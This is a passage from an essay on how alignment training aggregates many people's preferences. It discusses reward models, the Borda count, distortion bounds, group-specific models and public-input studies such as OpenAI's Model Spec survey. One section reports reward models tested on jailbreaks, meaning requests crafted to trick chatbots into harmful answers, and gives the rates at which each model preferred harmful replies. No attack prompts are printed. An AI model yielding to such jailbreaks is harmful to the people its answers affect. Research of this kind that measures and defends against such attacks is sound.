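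His argument assumes that separate domains can't come with a way to change the rules. Designers could add one, for instance by letting nine tenths of people amend them. But that would be a collective rule, and designers would need to decide whose votes counted and what the amendments could cover. A collective start isn't fully reversible either. Yudkowsky admits that a selfish 80 per cent of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He refused to prevent this with a list of rights, because he expected that if he wrote down ten, at least three would be wrong. Designers who are more confident about a few rights, such as a right not to be tortured, have good reason to include those and leave the rest to the collective process.

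If people have separate AIs but go on sharing one world, no AI needs to have anyone's values exactly right. Carlsmith observes that people already live together without the same values, partly because laws, incentives and limits on power keep any one person from ruling the others. Many AIs with different owners might preserve this arrangement. But a balance of power protects only those who have some power. If Ana can afford a far more capable AI than Ben, he has to rely on her restraint, much as he would if the designers had chosen her. To prevent this, the AIs would have to be roughly equal in strength or enforce common rules that their owners had agreed on.

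## What happens when systems are trained on many people's preferences

Personal AIs of equal strength are still hypothetical. Most people now share a few large models, which developers train partly on the choices of many labelers, who pick the better of two answers. Developers seldom choose a rule for combining the labelers' preferences, but their training method implies one that differs from averaging the labelers' utilities.

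### How pooled choices become one reward

The program that learns from these choices is a *reward model*. It gives each answer a number *r*, and usually assumes that a labeler picks answer *a* over answer *b* with this probability:

*P*(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)]))

The *Bradley–Terry model* uses the difference between two responses' rewards to calculate the probability that a labeler picks response *a* over response *b*. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 1/2, and if *a*'s reward is one point higher, it is 73 per cent. Developers adjust the rewards until the choices in their data are as probable as possible. If 60 per cent of labelers pick *a*, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

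The formula makes sense for one person who sometimes hesitates, because a small gap then means a weak preference. With many people, a gap of 0.41 could mean that everybody slightly prefers *a*, or that 60 per cent are certain about *a* and 40 per cent are equally certain about *b*. The reward model can't distinguish these cases, because it has no information about who made which choice.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Most users are well off and would rather read something else. Suppose there are ten students, with these utilities:

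| Answer | Each of eight richer students | Each of two poorer students | Average | Share who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 20% |
| Leaves it out | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 | 80% |

Mentioning the grant has the higher average utility, but the reward model gives a higher score to leaving it out, by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points. The scores would be the same if the grant mattered a hundred times more to the two poorer students, since each of them would still pick the same answer.

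### The Borda count

Pooling people's choices between only two answers amounts to a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by a different voting rule, the *Borda count*, if labelers compare every pair equally often and there is enough data. An answer's Borda count is the share of labelers who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

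The Borda count can go wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose five labelers compare three answers:

| Answer | Each of three labelers | Each of two labelers | Average | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.7 |
| Z | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

X has the highest average, and three of the five labelers prefer it to each of the others. But all five prefer Y to Z, which lifts Y's Borda count above X's, so the reward model scores Y highest. If the developers had left out Z, X would have won. The result depends on which answers the developers compare, so the Borda count violates Arrow's independence condition.

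Pooling replaces an answer's utility to each labeler with the share of the other answers that the labeler likes less, then averages those shares across labelers. This puts everyone on a common scale without anyone having to discuss it, but the scale records only the order of their preferences. In the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, the compromise M wins with a Borda count of 0.67, against 0.44 each for A, B and C, whether M is worth 0.7 to each person or only 0.3.

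Ignoring intensity can be an advantage. If 99 people and Felix, who wants them to suffer, ranked heaven, tribute and hell, the Borda count would choose heaven however bad hell was. An equal-range average would give Felix his tribute once hell was bad enough. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a rule that ignores intensity also ignores how strongly the poorer students feel.

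The reward model does rank answers by their average utility under some conditions, such as when labelers differ from the average at random, in the same way for every answer. That might hold for differences due to carelessness, but it fails when one answer matters a great deal to a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't always contain enough information. Under Borda count, labelers can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as they can under the other compromises between people's reports.

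Developers can at least find out where labelers disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one number. They used a public dataset in which half of the comparisons asked labelers for the more helpful answer and half for the more harmless one. They then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers:

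| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, low end of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each answer by the low end of its range penalizes answers on which the two sets of labels conflict. This nearly halved how often the model preferred harmful answers, but lowered accuracy on ordinary requests by two points. The disagreement in this test was between two instructions rather than two groups of people. For the grant, the same method could penalize the answer that poorer students need, because that is the answer on which they and richer students disagree most.

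### How much average utility pooling can lose

The examples so far assume that labelers always pick the answer they like better. Real people are less consistent, which is useful because how often someone picks *a* over *b* is evidence of how strongly they prefer it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much of the best possible average utility a training method can achieve with this evidence. They suppose that each user values answers between 0 and 1 and follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with *r* replaced by the user's own utility times a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose what they like. When β is 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99.3 per cent of the time, but picks the better of two answers that differ by 0.01 only 51.2 per cent of the time.

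As with the hospital sites, a method's distortion is a worst-case ratio, here of the best average utility to the average that the method achieves. Gölz and colleagues show why some distortion is unavoidable with a case like this, where β is 5:

1. Of 1,000 users, 25 value a special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0.
2. The other 975 value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01.
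3. When users compare the special answer with any other, the 25 nearly always pick it and the 975 pick it slightly less than half the time. In total it gets almost exactly 50 per cent.
4. The other answers also tie with one another, so if each user makes only one comparison, the data contain no sign of which answer is special.
5. The special answer has an average utility of 0.025, and each of the others has about 0.01. With many possible answers, a method that has to guess will almost certainly miss the best one, and end up with about 40 per cent of the best average.

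The 25 care a hundred times as much as the 975, but a probability can't go above 1. Their choices differ from an even split by 49.3 points and the others' by 1.25, which is only about 40 times as much. In general, when each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) × (1 + *e*^−β) / (1 − *e*^−β)

This is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.53 when it is 5, and 5.00 when it is 10. If a labeler made the same comparison many times, how often they chose each option would show how strong their preference was, and the problem would largely disappear, but labelers don't normally do that.

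The standard method can do worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that if the system may give any answer, the pooled reward model's distortion is at most the square of the formula (6.4 when β is 5). In practice, developers also keep the trained system close to the original model, which can make the distortion grow exponentially with β.

Suppose β is 5 and 97 of 100 users value answer *c* at 1, *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0. The other three value *b* at 1 and both *a* and *c* at 0. Nearly all the comparisons in the data involve *c*, but the original model hardly ever produces *c*, and training can't change that much. Answer *b* beats *c* 3.6 per cent of the time, because of its three supporters, while *a* beats *c* 3.2 per cent of the time. The reward model therefore ranks *b* above *a*, and training moves the system towards *b* (average utility 0.03) and away from *a* (average utility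 0.19). If labelers had compared *a* and *b* directly, *a* would have won about 71 per cent of the time.

An alternative called *Nash learning from human feedback* avoids this. It looks for a lottery over answers that no other permitted lottery would beat when people compare their results, rather than giving each answer a score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion equals the unavoidable minimum, even when the system has to stay close to the original model. With the five labelers who never hesitate, it chooses X, which beats both other answers by three votes to two. It still leaves out the grant, though, because leaving it out wins by eight votes to two.

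All these figures describe worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't measure how much users of any real system lose. The results still weaken one argument for averaging as it works in practice. A developer who pools thousands of people's choices may be serving what the paper calls a "mythical user", whose preferences nobody has, while believing that the system serves the average user.

### One shared model or several

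*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), an early response to this problem, applied Rawls's maximin rule. It trains a system for whichever group the system serves worst, rather than for the mythical user. In the college example, mentioning the grant is worth 0.5 to the worse-served group and omitting it is worth nothing to them, so a system trained this way would mention it. In a small test where some people wanted text with a positive tone and others wanted short text, the trained model produced text that was both. That conflict was fairly easy to resolve because a sentence can be both cheerful and short, whereas no sentence can both mention the grant and omit it.

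A rule that protects the worst-served group also needs a common scale for the groups' rewards. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that some people are easier to satisfy than others. Users who like concise answers tend to produce high rewards, and users who want very technical ones produce low rewards. A widely used training method treats these rewards as interchangeable. The paper instead judges each answer against the typical level and spread of rewards for users with the same preference. This approach is close to the equal-variance normalization that MacAskill and colleagues favour, and it raises the same question of whether a low reward means people are badly served or just hard to please.

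A system that knows something about its users can avoid many of these conflicts by giving different people different answers. The college chatbot could tell poorer students about the grant and not mention it to richer ones. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give the simplest case in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Half the users value one answer at 1 and the other at 0, and the other half do the reverse. Giving everyone the same answer, or the same lottery over the two answers, yields an average utility of 1/2. A system that can tell the two kinds of user apart can give each user the answer they prefer, which raises the average to 1.

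Groups usually overlap. A student may be poor, rural and the first in her family to apply to college. Ten groups can form 1,024 combinations, too many to train a separate model for each. Brodkey and colleagues propose a method that learns from one comparison per user and combines what it has learned about each group a person belongs to. They prove that it approaches the best possible worst-case distortion for every group at once. The data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups, but halving a group's size roughly doubles the total number of users the method needs.

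The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They gave it only one simulated comparison from each person and used held-back ratings to measure how satisfied each group was. For the worst-served group, the distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with one policy for everyone. That group therefore got about 93 per cent of the satisfaction that the best single policy for it would have provided, instead of 78 per cent. The method also lowered distortion for every other group they evaluated.

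This is better evidence than most, because the researchers could check what people thought of the coffee. But the advantage depends on the groups. Brodkey and colleagues prove that their method gets close to the best result for a group whose members share a favourite, but if group membership reveals nothing about people's preferences, no method can beat the old limit.

*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) also found that separate reward models matched each group of labelers better than a shared one did. The paper calls its work preliminary and notes that predicting people's known choices is a different test from producing answers they like. Another design sorts users into clusters and trains one reward model for each cluster. According to *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), such designs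 are based on the assumption that people are better served by a model that has never averaged over conflicting aims.

That assumption is reasonable for coffee, but personal models have the same limit as separate domains. If Ana, Ben and Chloe need one hospital, they can only use three personal models to learn more precisely what they disagree about.

### What people choose when they set the rule

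Researchers have also asked people directly which rule they want. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran five studies with 2,508 participants. They played a game in which members of a group harvested trees with an AI assistant's help, and some players had fields full of trees while others had few. Participants chose whether the assistant should raise the group's total harvest, mostly by helping in the richest fields, or give priority to the worst-off players.

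Some participants knew which field they would have, and others chose behind a veil of ignorance. Those behind the veil more often wanted the assistant to help the worst-off. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics adequately explained this. They mentioned fairness more often in their reasons. They were also more likely to keep their choice in a later round, when they knew their position and could have gained by changing it.

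This is some evidence that people who choose impartially care about more than maximizing the total, as Rawls expected. It doesn't show that they accept maximin, which rules out even trivial losses to the worst-off. The harvest also doesn't measure utility, so if an extra tree is worth more to a player who has few, an AI that maximized total utility might also help the worst-off.

Jared Moore, Yejin Choi and Sydney Levine avoided part of this difficulty in *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) by showing participants how much different groups valued each option. They compared a rule that picks the option with the highest sum of utilities with one that picks the option with the highest product, as Nash's bargaining solution does. Option D is worth 1 each to Ben and Chloe and 0 to Ana, while option E is worth 0.6 to each of the three. D has the higher sum (2 against 1.8), but E has the higher product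 (0.216 against 0). Participants strongly preferred the compromises that the product rule picked. The researchers also put the questions to large language models, whose judgements differed from people's in important ways.

Designers can't simply replace the sum with the product, because the product depends on where each person's zero is set. With a disagreement point of −2 for each of the three people, D's product is 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 and E's is 2.6 × 2.6 × 2.6, or about 17.6, so the product now favours D. The zero was already set in the experiment, but in real life people would have to agree on it.

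Both experiments suggest that people dislike a plain total when it leaves somebody with very little. Neither experiment supports selection, which usually leaves more people with little, but participants weren't given that option.

### Public input on OpenAI's rules

Companies have begun to consult the public about how their systems should behave. In August 2025, OpenAI published *Collective alignment*, which reports the results of a survey about its Model Spec. It begins by stating that "No single person or institution should define how an ideal AI should behave" for everyone. The company recruited about 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and came from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and all of them could read English.

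Each participant looked at 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with these rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

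OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher caught things the automated process missed, such as participants' concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent.

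The project concentrated on preferences that participants shared and mostly set aside their disagreements, leaving cases where no single default would satisfy everyone for later research. Company staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, products already in development and risks that participants couldn't see in a single conversation. They adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

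According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news summary, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because someone could use it to target individual voters on a large scale. The company postponed a change that would have allowed erotica for consenting adults.

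OpenAI may well have been right to refuse. A person who ranks four answers to one request has little reason to think about a million similar requests from a political campaign. But the refusal also shows that OpenAI had the final say. The company acknowledges that it didn't check its final proposals with participants, and that a heavily automated update process may not seem legitimate. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes an open process within OpenAI, in which any employee can suggest changes and staff from across the company approve the final version. The people who decide therefore treat the public's preferences as evidence, with no fixed weight. Ben, who objected that designers might impose an average without asking him, could now say that they asked but still made the decision themselves.

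A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), kept more of the disagreement. It used what the same participants had written about what a good answer should do or avoid. Participants had also rated such criteria from −10 to 10, with numbers further from zero showing that they cared more. The researchers published about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other, while the core version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per request.

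For one request, about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes a criterion against adding moral or religious commentary unless asked and another for including relevant Islamic context. The core version has neither. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the participants' dominant views, because it favours the strongest signals.

The full version scores an answer by adding up the mean ratings of the criteria the answer meets, each multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated that criterion. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore has twice the influence of one with the same mean rating that only its author rated. This is a real example of combining people's preferences by strength, and it includes an unexplained choice of the kind Baum describes, since there is no particular reason to use the fourth root.

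The researchers tested the scores on 982 people, 297 of them new, who ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one just over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs. The core version did about as well as the full one. A single standard can thus describe a crowd's preferences fairly well but predict a particular member's poorly.

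### The missing comparison with one person

All these studies deal with something much smaller than the choice between averaging and selection for a powerful AI. A labeler comparing two answers about schools sees only the text, not what happens to a child at either school, and may prefer the answer that sounds more confident. OpenAI adds that its participants judged each difference separately, without having to trade one principle against another. The coffee ratings are closer to utilities over outcomes because people had tasted the coffee, but the stakes were low.

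Few of the studies compare pooling with using one person's preferences. The examples in this section show why the comparison would be worth making. Suppose labelers always pick what they like better. The average utility under each method is then:

| Example | Average of true utilities | Pooled reward model | One labeler drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pell Grant | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Answers X, Y and Z | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
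| M worth 0.7 to each | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| M worth 0.3 to each | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

An average of true utilities never does worse than the lottery by this measure, because it always picks the option with the highest average. The pooled reward model does worse than the lottery in three of the four examples and has a large advantage only when a good compromise exists. We made up these numbers to illustrate the rules, so they aren't evidence of which situation is more common.

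Researchers could find out with data they already have. In the coffee study, they could serve everyone the favourite of one randomly chosen person, repeat this for each person, and compare the ratings. They could also test the case for a well-chosen person by training a model on one careful labeler's choices and asking other people whether they prefer its answers to those of a model trained on many labelers' choices. Neither test would show how that labeler would treat everyone else if given real power over them.
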